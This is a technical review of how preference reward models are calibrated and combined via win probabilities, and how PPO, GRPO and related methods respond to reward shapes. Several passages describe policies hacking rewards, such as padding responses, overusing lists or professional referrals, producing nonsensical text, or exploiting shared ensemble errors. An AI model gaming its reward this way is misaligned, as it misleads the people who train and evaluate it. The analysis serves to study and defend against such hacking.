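Reward models trained on ratings don't have a Bradley-Terry unit. Thies and colleagues therefore excluded two models from their comparison that were trained by quantile regression, which predicts points in a distribution of ratings. The scores of such a model can still be converted to win probabilities if someone fits a conversion. *WildReward* (2026) trains a model on conversations with real users to predict ordered ratings, and converts a score gap with σ(a · gap + b). With a and b fitted on half of a benchmark, the average error on the other half was below 3 per cent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a probability for every rating a response might get. The win probability is then the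 chance that one response's rating exceeds the other's, which a program can calculate directly from the predicted probabilities.

Ties are another problem because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for them. Suppose that of 100 judges, 15 prefer the new response, 5 prefer the reference and 80 see no difference. A reward model trained without the ties learns a win probability of 15/20, or 0.75. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 0.55. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) counts ties as half-wins in its measure of reward-model error. The choice matters for the averaged reward because dropping ties makes a dimension on which most judges see no difference look like one with a clear winner.

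Preferences can also be circular. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists transitivity among the Bradley-Terry model's unrealistic assumptions. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a win probability of 0.5 for every pair. With A as the reference, B should get 0.3 and C 0.7. The calibration error wouldn't reveal this, because all the predictions fall into one group, where the wins and losses balance out.

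Thies and colleagues found some evidence, outside language modelling, that reducing preferences to one strength per item harms calibration. They predicted people's rankings of films and political parties. Separate classifiers for each pair of items, corrected with a fitted sigmoid, gave the best-calibrated pairwise probabilities, but calibration became poor when the researchers converted those probabilities into Bradley-Terry strengths. People's preferences may not have fitted the Bradley-Terry formula, or the separate estimates may have been too noisy to combine.

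The predictions get less reliable at the extremes, because ordinary datasets have too few comparisons to tell one very large gap from another. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* notes that the data needed for a Bradley-Terry fit can grow exponentially with the largest reward. Sun and colleagues prove an error bound for score gaps that grows roughly in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the win probability. Near p = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the gap, but near 0.98 it corresponds to about 0.5. Converting gaps back into win probabilities shrinks these errors, which is an advantage over adding raw scores. Taking the logarithm of the win probability loses this advantage for responses far below the reference, because there the logarithm changes almost as fast as the raw score.

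### How a stretched scale changes the winner

In an example with two reward models, response U scores one point above the reference on the first, and response V scores 0.8 points above it on the second.

| Response | First gap | Second gap | Average | Average after doubling the second model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | +1 | 0 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| V | 0 | +0.8 | 0.595 | 0.666 |

Doubling the second model's scores changes none of its rankings, but V now wins. Any factor above 1.25 also makes V win. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same reversal above the same factor, so the log-sum does not prevent it.

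Stretching a reward model's scale can reduce its dimension's influence. If two responses lead the reference by 2 and 3 points, their win probabilities are 0.881 and 0.953, a difference of 0.072. Doubling the scores changes the probabilities to 0.982 and 0.998, a difference of only 0.016. An overconfident reward model therefore has too much influence when both responses score close to the reference and too little when both are well ahead of it, and no fixed weight in the average can correct both errors.

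### Fitting a temperature to each reward model

The standard repair is to divide the score gap by a positive number before applying the sigmoid:

win probability on dimension i = σ(gap_i/τ_i).

The temperature τ_i pulls the probabilities towards 0.5 when it is above 1 and pushes them away from 0.5 when it is below 1. The reward model itself does not change. The team finds τ_i by dividing each pair's reward gap by it and minimising the average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out preferences.

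For the accuracy model measured earlier, the loss behaves like this:

| τ | Average loss | Predictions for gaps of 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.731, 0.881, 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.622, 0.731, 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.584 | 0.583, 0.661, 0.791 |
| Observed win rates | | 0.625, 0.725, 0.880 |

A finer search puts the minimum at τ = 2.02. At τ = 2, the calibration error falls from 0.125 to about 0.004, but a fair test needs pairs not used in the fit.

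If this is the second reward model in the example with U and V, its doubled gap of 1.6 becomes 0.79, V's average falls back to 0.594, and U wins again. But the first model's temperature has to be fitted too. If it were 1.3, U's average would be 0.592 and V would be very slightly ahead.

Estimating τ doesn't take much data because it is a single number. Its standard error is about 0.15 with these 1,000 pairs and would be nearly 0.5 with 100. Getting the right kind of pairs is harder. The labels must be about the dimension in question, since an overall preference can't show whether a clarity model is overconfident about clarity. The pairs should resemble those the model will score in training, each comparing a policy response with a reference response, and should include the closely matched pairs that data cleaning tends to remove.

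The labels should also come from individual judges rather than majority votes. If 70 per cent of judges prefer a response, a majority of three will prefer it 78 per cent of the time. A temperature fitted to these majority votes therefore gives the chance that a panel of three prefers the response, and it makes score gaps about 1.5 times as large as they should be for predicting a single judge.

Fitting τ to the judges' choices limits the harm from an uninformative reward model. If the model's scores have no relation to those choices, the best τ is infinitely large, every win probability becomes 0.5, and the dimension drops out of the reward. But τ can't change the order of two responses, fix a circular preference, or correct a model that is overconfident about science and underconfident about cooking.

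*Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes something close to a temperature per dimension. It groups annotations by the values behind them and divides the score gap by a temperature learned for each group. It learns these temperatures as model parameters during training, whereas the repair described here fits them afterward on separate data. If the network and the temperatures learn from the same labels, both can fit the same chance patterns in those labels.

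### Disagreement among annotators acts as a weight

Even if every reward model is perfectly calibrated, the average gives more weight to dimensions on which annotators agree, whether or not those dimensions matter more. A dimension on which they often disagree has win probabilities near 0.5, so it can't move the average far. In the earlier example, where people judged clarity easily and accuracy with difficulty, a response one unit of quality better than the reference had a win probability of 0.88 on clarity and 0.62 on accuracy. For a response that starts level with the reference, a one-unit improvement therefore raises the average over the two dimensions by 0.19 if it is in clarity, but by only 0.06 if it is in accuracy.

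This is worth correcting when annotators disagree because the task is hard, since facts matter no less when they take time to check. Annotators with a reference book and an extra ten minutes might agree 88 per cent of the time on accuracy as well, and the same response would then earn more reward. Better labels are the cleanest solution. Failing that, a team can give accuracy 3.1 times the weight of clarity, which makes the two one-unit improvements count equally. Any fixed weight is a compromise, because the ratio would need to be 4 for very small improvements and about 1.6 for improvements of three units.

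The main argument against correcting for noisy labels is that they also make the reward model less accurate. A weight of 3.1 amplifies the accuracy model's mistakes as well as its correct judgments, and a policy trained on the combined reward will learn to exploit those mistakes. The argument is stronger when people disagree because of taste. If 55 per cent of people like a formal tone and 45 per cent don't, a heavier weight on tone mainly favours the preference of a narrow majority.

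A win probability of 0.5 can mean that raters are indifferent or that two groups of them have strong, opposing preferences. Thies and colleagues want predictions that separate consensus from contested cases. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that predicting a distribution of ratings allows this, because the distribution can have two peaks, one for each group. Reducing the distribution to a win probability discards that information.

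A team could find out why its annotators disagree by showing them the same pairs twice, some weeks apart. Annotators who change their own answers are finding the task hard, while those who repeat their answers but disagree with each other differ in taste. If the task is hard, giving the reward model a higher weight is reasonable, provided it ranks responses well enough. That weight belongs in the average, where everyone can see it, rather than in the temperature τ, because lowering τ would make the win probabilities wrong.

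Annotators sometimes disagree even about overall quality. Fu and colleagues report that two members of the team behind Preference as Reward, the method that trains on σ(gap), compared 200 pairs of responses and agreed on 78 per cent of them. If all pairs were equally hard and there were no ties, that rate would mean each annotator picked the more popular response about 87 per cent of the time. A reward model that gave its higher-scored response an average win probability of 95 per cent on such pairs would be overconfident, however well it ranked them.

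### Where predictions lose touch with the judge

A reward model that is calibrated on held-out pairs may not stay calibrated during training, because training changes the responses. Fu and colleagues tested this by training Gemma2-2B with PPO. They compared the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's responses over the starting model's with the win rate as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. At first the two rose together. Once the predicted preference passed about 0.8, the relationship weakened, and a higher prediction no longer reliably indicated a better response.

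A win probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of only 1.39, so a policy can reach it early in training. A uniformly stretched scale also doesn't easily explain the break. If scores were doubled, for example, a true probability of 0.60 would become a prediction of 0.69, so the mismatch would have been visible well below 0.8. More likely, the policy had begun to produce responses that the reward model scored highly for reasons that had little to do with their quality. If so, fitting a temperature before training wouldn't have prevented the break.

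Fu and colleagues argue that bounding the reward limits how hard training pushes into this unreliable region. A response with a win probability of 0.8 can gain at most another 0.2. But the protection increases gradually, and at 0.8 the sigmoid's slope is still nearly two thirds of its maximum.

Bounding also doesn't correct wrong predictions. Suppose a response exploits the clarity model and gets a win probability of 0.98 on clarity, where real judges would give it 0.40. It is level with the reference on accuracy, so it gets 0.50 there and averages 0.74. It beats an honest response with correct win probabilities of 0.75 and 0.70, which averages 0.725, even though the exploiting response's true average is 0.45.

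Capping each win probability at 0.8 would reverse this result, since the exploit's average would drop to 0.65, but it would also stop rewarding real improvements above 0.8. The threshold comes from one small language model with one reward model and one judge, so a team would have to find its own for every dimension. It should also monitor each dimension separately, because an average of 0.79 can come from 0.98 and 0.60.

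### Errors that several reward models share

Another defence is to train several reward models for the same dimension and be cautious where they disagree. *RewardUQ* turns such disagreement into a range. If the ensemble gives the response a score of 1 and the reference a score of 0, each uncertain by half a point, the score gap could be from 0 to 2 and the win probability from 0.50 to 0.88. A cautious team could train on the lower probability.

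An ensemble helps only with errors that differ between the models. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that errors common to all the reward models survive in the ensemble. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which cites their result, explains why geometrically. The error of model i on a response can be written as c + dᵢ, where c is the average error across the models and the dᵢ add up to zero. The ensemble's average score is wrong by exactly c. The disagreement between the models depends only on the dᵢ, so it cannot reveal c, and a search for high-scoring responses can exploit c freely.

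Averaging more models has limited benefit when their errors are correlated. If the errors are equally large and have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging five models leaves 68 per cent of the error variance of a single model, and averaging a hundred leaves 60 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to averaging over dimensions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that reward models commonly score longer responses higher. Suppose padding adds half a point to a response's score on every dimension. A response that was level with the reference now has a win probability of 0.622 on each dimension, so its average is 0.622 whether there are two dimensions or ten. If only one model in ten had this fault, the average would rise by 0.012. Taking the product or the lowest win probability doesn't help, since those rise too. Fitting temperatures may not reveal the problem either, because if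 annotators also favour long responses, their labels will support the predictions.

Retraining a reward model on known exploits may not prevent new ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the exploits a policy had found in an earlier run. It was about as accurate on test pairs as the original model. When a new policy trained against it, the reward kept climbing while the policy's results on a separate evaluation, MindEval, rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. A fixed test set couldn't have shown this, because none of its responses came from the new policy. To catch such errors, a team has to keep sending the policy's latest responses to judges and compare their verdicts with the predicted win probabilities on each dimension.

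## What happens when a policy is trained on these rewards

PPO and GRPO both convert a reward into an advantage before they update the policy. The advantage measures how much better a response did than expected. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The two algorithms compute the advantage differently, so flattening the reward with a sigmoid doesn't have the same effect in both.

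### PPO and its critic

At every token, PPO's critic predicts the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, each shrunk slightly by a discount factor d for every token of delay. The critic is trained to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns. Fu and colleagues, who train on σ(gap), argue that very large rewards make the returns vary so much that the critic can't learn to predict them. They say this makes the advantages unreliable and the policy updates too aggressive.

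They support this with a bound. Suppose the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1. The return can't be larger in size than 1 + d + d² + …, which is 1/(1 − d), so it lies in an interval of width 2/(1 − d). The variance of any quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the squared width, which gives

Var(return) ≤ 1/(1 − d)².

With their setting of d = 0.999, the bound is one million, which is far too loose to explain how training behaves with a reward that never exceeds 1. A much tighter limit holds because the policy receives the win probability only once, at the last token. The win probability's contribution to any return therefore lies between 0 and 1 and has a variance of at most 0.25. The KL penalties at the other tokens also affect the return, but with a coefficient of 0.005 they stay small unless the policy has moved a long way.

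Neither limit is a reason to prefer the sigmoid in particular, since any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies both. Fu and colleagues also show that the critic's loss is steadier with win probabilities than with raw scores. Part of this comes from the smaller scale alone, because dividing every reward by ten divides squared errors by a hundred. A better argument for their explanation is that raw scores can keep climbing during training, so the critic has to keep learning a new range, while win probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

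Their version of PPO also standardises the advantages across each batch, so the overall size of the rewards doesn't determine the size of the updates. But each batch covers many prompts, so the sigmoid still has its intended effect of giving a prompt less influence than the others when all the policy's responses to it are almost certain to beat the reference.

### What GRPO undoes

GRPO standardises within each prompt's group of responses:

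advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Here are two groups of four responses, one close to certain victory and one spread around the reference:

| Win probabilities | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The advantages are identical, because each reward in the second group is 20 times the corresponding reward in the first, minus 19. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that standardised rewards don't change when the original rewards are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. So GRPO restores the influence of prompts where the policy already beats the reference response, even though the sigmoid was supposed to reduce it. This follows from the formula, but Fu and colleagues don't discuss it.

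GRPO's standardisation of rewards within each group could matter for reward hacking. In the calibration test, predictions above about 0.8 no longer reliably indicated quality, but if a group's predictions ranged only from 0.96 to 0.99, GRPO would train on those differences as strongly as on larger ones. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar effect in language-model agents, under the heading "bounded returns, unbounded advantages". When every attempt in a group failed, the rewards differed mainly in a small bonus for predicting the next observation, and standardising scaled that difference up to the size of any other.

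The sigmoid's effect within a group partly survives, because the sigmoid changes the relative gaps between rewards as well as shrinking them. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about another non-linear reward transformation. Suppose three ordinary responses score 0, 1 and 2 points above the reference, and a fourth exploits an error in the reward model and scores 10 points above it.

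| Score gap | Advantage from raw scores | Win probability | Advantage from win probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.82 | 0.500 | −1.49 |
| 1 | −0.57 | 0.731 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.32 | 0.881 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 1.000 | 1.19 |

With raw scores, only the exploit has a positive advantage, so training makes all three honest responses less likely. With win probabilities, the best honest response also gets a positive advantage, though the exploit's is still the largest in the group. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that advantages with the wrong sign, like that of the best honest response under raw scores, often cause reward hacking, because the sign determines whether a response becomes more or less likely.

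GRPO also limits each advantage in a group of G responses to at most √(G − 1), however extreme the reward (*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, 2026). The limit is 1.73 for four responses and 2 for the groups of five that Fu and colleagues use. An extreme score therefore can't cause an enormous update even without the sigmoid, though it can still push the other responses' advantages closer together.

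A team that wants to keep the flattening can subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) recommends this for graded rewards because a group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 differs much more in quality than one scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its diagnostic run, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. Without the division, however, a saturated sigmoid can stop training. *SHIFT* (2026) reports this for a video generator trained on the sigmoid of a discriminator's output, where the differences within groups almost vanished. The team wants training to stop if the responses are all excellent, but not if they are all bad.

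### Wang and colleagues: the log-sigmoid at equal distance

Before combining helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues trained policies on each one separately, comparing raw scores with log σ(gap) as the reward. They used the same small PaLM-2 model and 220-million-parameter reward models as in the combined experiment. The references were the 85th percentile for helpfulness and canned refusals for harmlessness.

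They trained policies on each reward with different KL coefficients, then compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. A policy trained with the log-sigmoid needs a smaller coefficient to move the same distance, so a comparison at equal coefficients would have mixed the effect of the reward's shape with the effect of the penalty's strength. For helpfulness, the coefficients ran from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores and from about 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid.

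Two models judged the results. Under the first, a larger reward model, a response won if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on helpfulness, or the 95th on harmlessness. The second, a larger PaLM-2 model, compared each response with a random one from the starting model. It judged each pair eight times in each order, and the majority decided the winner. The log-sigmoid had the higher win rate at every distance, on both tasks and with both judges.

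The percentile test somewhat favours the log-sigmoid for helpfulness, since its reward levels off above the same 85th percentile that defines a win. The second judge's comparisons don't use this threshold, so it is reassuring that they agree with the percentile test.

Wang and colleagues also compared the spread of scores for pairs of policies at about the same distance. The log-sigmoid policy had fewer very low and very high scores. This is expected if training mainly improves responses below the reference, with little added reward for making good ones better.

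They then counted how often the policies used two shortcuts, which are habits a reward model favours whether or not they improve the response. The helpfulness shortcut was formatting the response as a list, and the harmlessness shortcut was telling the user to consult a professional. They found the second by sorting the responses of a policy trained on raw scores into topics, then searched all the policies' responses for words such as "therapist", "doctor", "lawyer" and "police". Policies trained on raw scores used both shortcuts heavily, and those trained on the log-sigmoid used them much less.

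Some of those lists and referrals were presumably good advice, so the counts overstate hacking. The search also started from patterns found in the raw-score policy's responses, so it would have missed a different shortcut if the log-sigmoid policy had developed one.

### Fu and colleagues: nine rewards under PPO

Fu and colleagues compared more methods but used a single KL coefficient. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on the preferred responses from UltraFeedback, trained a reward model of the same size that ranked about 70 per cent of test pairs correctly, and ran PPO for one pass through the roughly 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 compared the responses of each run's final policy with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, and rated the policy from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would win if its responses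 were no longer than its opponent's.

| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Raw score, standardised with running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Raw score, clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Raw score, rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
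| Score from five reward models with averaged parameters | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Two methods that changed how the reward model was trained also ended with a win rate of zero. A win rate near zero means the responses had become useless. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on raw scores produced a nonsensical string of technical and poetic words. Another, when asked to compare the prices of a Caribbean trip and a trip to Las Vegas, praised the Caribbean at length and gave no prices.

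Clipping failed even though it limits every reward, probably because the limit follows the running mean and so rises as the policy pushes its scores up. The limits of a win probability stay fixed as long as the references don't change.

The success of min-max scaling is harder to reconcile with the case for the sigmoid, because within any short stretch of training the scaling is linear. If raw scores have ranged over 20 points, min-max scaling divides every difference by 20. For the ideal policy, this is equivalent to keeping the raw scores and multiplying the KL coefficient by 20. Fu and colleagues found in a separate test that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. The sigmoid also shrinks differences, by a factor of at least four. So some of the gap between 0.1 and 70.8 per cent probably comes from a KL penalty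 that was far too weak for raw scores. Comparing the policies at equal KL distance would have shown how much.

The gap between the methods widened when training continued for a second pass through the data. Win rates fell for min-max scaling and the averaged reward models but stayed high for the sigmoid.

The choice of checkpoint also matters, because the table compares policies at the end of training, long after the raw-score policy had collapsed. Fu and colleagues say that the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays near its best for longer, so a team doesn't need to stop at exactly the right moment. The training reward also levels off during this period, which the team can use as a signal to stop without running repeated evaluations.

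### Other base models and optimisers

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared only raw scores and win probabilities on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogues. They used four base models and three algorithms. The third algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), uses a critic, as PPO does, but doesn't limit the size of each update. GPT-5-nano judged the trained models' responses against the starting model's.

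| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declines after about 10,000 steps; sigmoid keeps improving | Raw falls to 0.40; sigmoid stays near 0.74 | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw collapses to zero; sigmoid stable | Raw falls from about 0.5 to zero; sigmoid improves modestly | Both decline slightly late on |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapses; sigmoid stays above 0.6 | Both stable | Raw falls from 0.68 to 0.52; sigmoid ends near 0.62 |
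| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little gain | Raw reaches 0.84; sigmoid 0.81 |

The sigmoid clearly helped in three of four comparisons with PPO, two of four with A2C and one of four with GRPO. For Qwen3-4B under GRPO, raw scores came out three percentage points ahead, which could be chance with 256 test prompts. Fu and colleagues suspect that this model's earlier training in reasoning makes it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

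They think the sigmoid works largely by keeping the critic stable, and they read its smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic, as support. The dramatic collapses fit that view, since they happened only with PPO and A2C. But GRPO's standardisation would also produce this pattern, because it already limits extreme advantages and undoes part of the sigmoid's flattening. The Llama model fits the critic explanation poorly. With raw scores, it trained stably under A2C, which has a critic, and hacked the reward under GRPO, which doesn't. Training with Dr. GRPO could separate the two explanations, because it has no critic and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the sigmoid helped there as much as it does in PPO, stabilising the critic couldn't be the main reason it works.

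Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model, matched or beat both rewards in several of these comparisons. With Llama, for example, it reached about 0.74, against 0.62 for the sigmoid under GRPO. A team with one preference dataset may therefore not need either reward. With several qualities, DPO still requires someone to combine them to decide which response in a pair is better, as Wang and colleagues note.

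Two members of the team judged 200 pairs by hand, taken from all stages of a PPO run with the sigmoid. One preferred the policy's response in 70.0 per cent of the pairs and the other in 71.5 per cent. GPT-5-nano preferred it in 68.5 per cent and agreed with each person on about three quarters of the pairs. So the policy's lead over its starting model is probably real. The check included no responses from a policy trained on raw scores, so it offers no human evidence on which reward is better.

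### Why the two papers disagree about the log-sigmoid

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the log-sigmoid beat raw scores everywhere. In those by Fu and colleagues, it also did much better than raw scores, with a win rate of 47.6 per cent against 0.1 per cent, but it left the policy slightly worse than the starting model. The papers therefore differ on whether the log-sigmoid is good enough, and several features of the experiments could explain that.

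The KL penalty seems to be the most important difference. Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005, a quarter of the smallest value that Wang and colleagues used with the log-sigmoid for helpfulness. The ratio is only a rough guide because the reward models' scales also differ, but it suggests that Fu and colleagues' log-sigmoid policy could move much further from its starting point and exploit more of the reward models' errors.

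The choice of reference makes this worse. Both teams set the log-sigmoid's reference at the 85th percentile, so its level alone can't explain why their results differ. But Fu and colleagues used ordinary samples as references for the plain sigmoid they compared it with. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 2, an average response starts 2.1 points below the 85th percentile, where the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.89. Under the plain sigmoid, it starts near the centre, where the slope is 0.25. The same improvement in score therefore raised the reward about 3.6 times as much under the log-sigmoid, with the same KL penalty, so the log-sigmoid effectively had a weaker penalty as well as a different shape.

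Wang and colleagues also didn't correct for length, so a policy like the log-sigmoid one could have counted as a success in their experiment. The log-sigmoid policy's responses were over 70 per cent longer than the starting model's, and its win rate without length control was 53.8 per cent, which put it ahead of that model. It also scored higher on MT-Bench, at 4.82 against 4.56.

The remaining differences are harder to assess. UltraFeedback covers general instructions, while Anthropic's data consists of dialogues. The two teams' reward models will also have had different errors for a policy to exploit. Fu and colleagues judged one checkpoint, at the end of a run in which the policy was already hacking the reward, while Wang and colleagues reported results at a range of distances from the starting model. Neither team compared σ(gap) with log σ(gap) using the same references and at the same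 distance from the starting model, which is the comparison a team would want when choosing between them.

A small pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared reward shapes using GRPO, which removes differences in the rewards' overall size. A teacher model judged the policy's answers to mathematics and programming problems, and the reward was its probability p for the desired verdict, log p, the logit of p, or a plain yes or no. Log p gave the largest gains in accuracy, 21.0 percentage points in mathematics and 5.7 in programming, and the yes-or-no reward had the smallest average gain. The pilot used one random seed and no reference responses, and it measured correct answers instead of preferences. Still, it suggests that the log-sigmoid's poor results under PPO aren't due to a general weakness of logarithms.

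### An independent test from 2026

A search for replications found one independent test of the sigmoid reward. In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used this reward as a baseline for their own method. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues and on mathematics problems. On the dialogues, an AI judge scored each response from 0 to 1.

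| Task and model | Raw reward | Sigmoid reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| Dialogues, 4B | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| Mathematics, 1.7B | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Mathematics, 4B | 54.8% | 55.0% |

The sigmoid may have had almost nothing to do with the small gains on dialogues. The reward model, ArmoRM, scores responses on a very narrow scale. In the 1.7B runs, the average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.051 before training to about 0.084 after it. The sigmoid's slope changes by less than 0.3 per cent between a score gap of 0 and a gap of 0.1, so it is practically a straight line over this range, and GRPO cancels linear changes to the reward. Unless Zhou and colleagues stretched the scores first, the two rewards would have given nearly the same advantages.

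The mathematics results help show how much scores vary by chance. The reward there was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer in a group is compared with the same references, the sigmoid still gives all the correct answers one value and all the wrong ones another, so GRPO computes the same advantages as it would without the sigmoid. The differences of −0.5 and +0.2 points in the table are therefore probably noise between runs, and the dialogue gains could be too.

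### From one reward to several

These experiments support the claim that a reward that levels off delays exploitation of a single reward model, at least under PPO with a weak KL penalty. Because they used only one reward, they can't show whether averaging win probabilities strikes a good balance between qualities. Of the training runs in this section, only the helpful-and-harmless experiment combined separate preference reward models, and it used the log-sum.

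GRPO's standardisation is less of a problem with several dimensions than these results might suggest. It cancels the flattening between prompts, but it can't reverse a change in how the dimensions trade off within one group. Take P, Q and R from the moon example as a group of three:

| Response | Advantage from the raw sum | Advantage from the averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| P (clear, with a mistake) | 1.11 | 0.21 |
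| Q (correct, a little heavy) | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| R (reference) | −1.31 | −1.32 |

Training mainly reinforces the response with the mistake when it uses the raw sum, but the correct response when it uses the averaged reward. A null result for a single reward under GRPO is therefore not evidence against using win probabilities to combine several rewards.

Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, but this advice doesn't carry over unchanged to an average of several rewards. The average can keep rising because accuracy is improving, long after clarity has saturated and the policy has begun to exploit the clarity model. This is another reason to monitor each dimension separately.

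The KL coefficient needs adjusting too. When the reward is an average over ten dimensions, one more point on a single dimension adds at most 0.025 to it, compared with at most 0.25 when that dimension is the only one. If the coefficient stays at 0.005, the KL penalty is ten times as strong relative to an improvement in one dimension, but unchanged relative to an improvement in all ten.

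## Other ways to make several rewards comparable

The averaged reward needs a reference response for every prompt, and it balances the dimensions properly only if each reward model's scale is about right. Other methods don't need a reference response, don't depend on the scale, or both.

### Running z-scores and min-max scaling

The simplest correction is to keep a running mean and standard deviation of each reward model's recent scores. Subtracting the mean from each new score and dividing by the standard deviation gives a z-score. Clarity and accuracy scores, for example, then both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This method doesn't require a reference response.

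The running statistics cover many prompts, so z-scoring doesn't remove the prompt shift. The shift also distorts the scale, because differences between prompts add to the standard deviation. These differences made up 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in the six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured. After z-scoring, the standard deviation within a prompt would be √0.66 = 0.81 for the model at 34 per cent and √0.36 = 0.60 for the model at 64 per cent. With equal weights, the first model would count about a third more than the second when the policy chooses between responses to the same prompt.

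The statistics also change during training. Once nearly all responses are equally clear, the standard deviation of the clarity scores falls, and dividing by it enlarges the small differences that remain. A team can avoid this by computing the statistics once, on the starting model's responses, but then the z-score only applies a fixed weight and offset.

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, which puts every score between 0 and 1. It did nearly as well as the sigmoid when Fu and colleagues trained on one reward. With several rewards, an outlier in one can change their relative weights. Suppose clarity scores have ranged from 4 to 9, so the three-point gap between P and Q in the moon example becomes 0.6. If a garbled response then scores −15, the range grows from 5 to 24 and the gap shrinks to 0.125.

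### Standardising each reward within a group

GRPO adds the rewards first and then standardises the total within each prompt's group of responses, so the reward with the largest spread still dominates. *MO-GRPO* quantifies this effect. For example, two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with GRPO's advantage. MO-GRPO instead standardises each reward separately within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 1/√2, or about 0.71.

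A translation experiment used two rewards, a learned measure of accuracy and a formula for the readability of the Japanese. With GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and some of its output was in English. GPT-4o-mini preferred its output to the untrained model's in only 35.6 per cent of cases. When the rewards were standardised separately, readability rose only to 0.69, but the win rate was 68.8 per cent.

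Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same separate standardisation and add another step. For reward i and one response in a group, they compute

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean of rᵢ)/(group standard deviation of rᵢ).

They add these up, with weights if the team wants them, as A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ. Finally they standardise A over the whole batch of prompts:

advantage = (A − batch mean)/(batch standard deviation + ε),

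where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The batch step keeps the updates from growing as a team adds rewards. Without it, some of their runs failed to converge.

Standardising each reward on its own removes both its prompt shift and its scale, without a reference. For the moon question, before the batch step:

| Response | Clarity, standardised | Accuracy, standardised | Sum |
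|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.37 | −1.18 | 0.20 |
| Q | −0.39 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| R | −0.98 | −0.09 | −1.07 |

The correct response ranks first, and it would still rank first if the accuracy scores were a tenth as large. With the averaged reward, that change would put P ahead of it, 0.731 to 0.628.

### The argument about lost distinctions

Liu and colleagues make a different argument for their method. Take a group of two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. They compare the advantages for different pairs of totals:

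| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |

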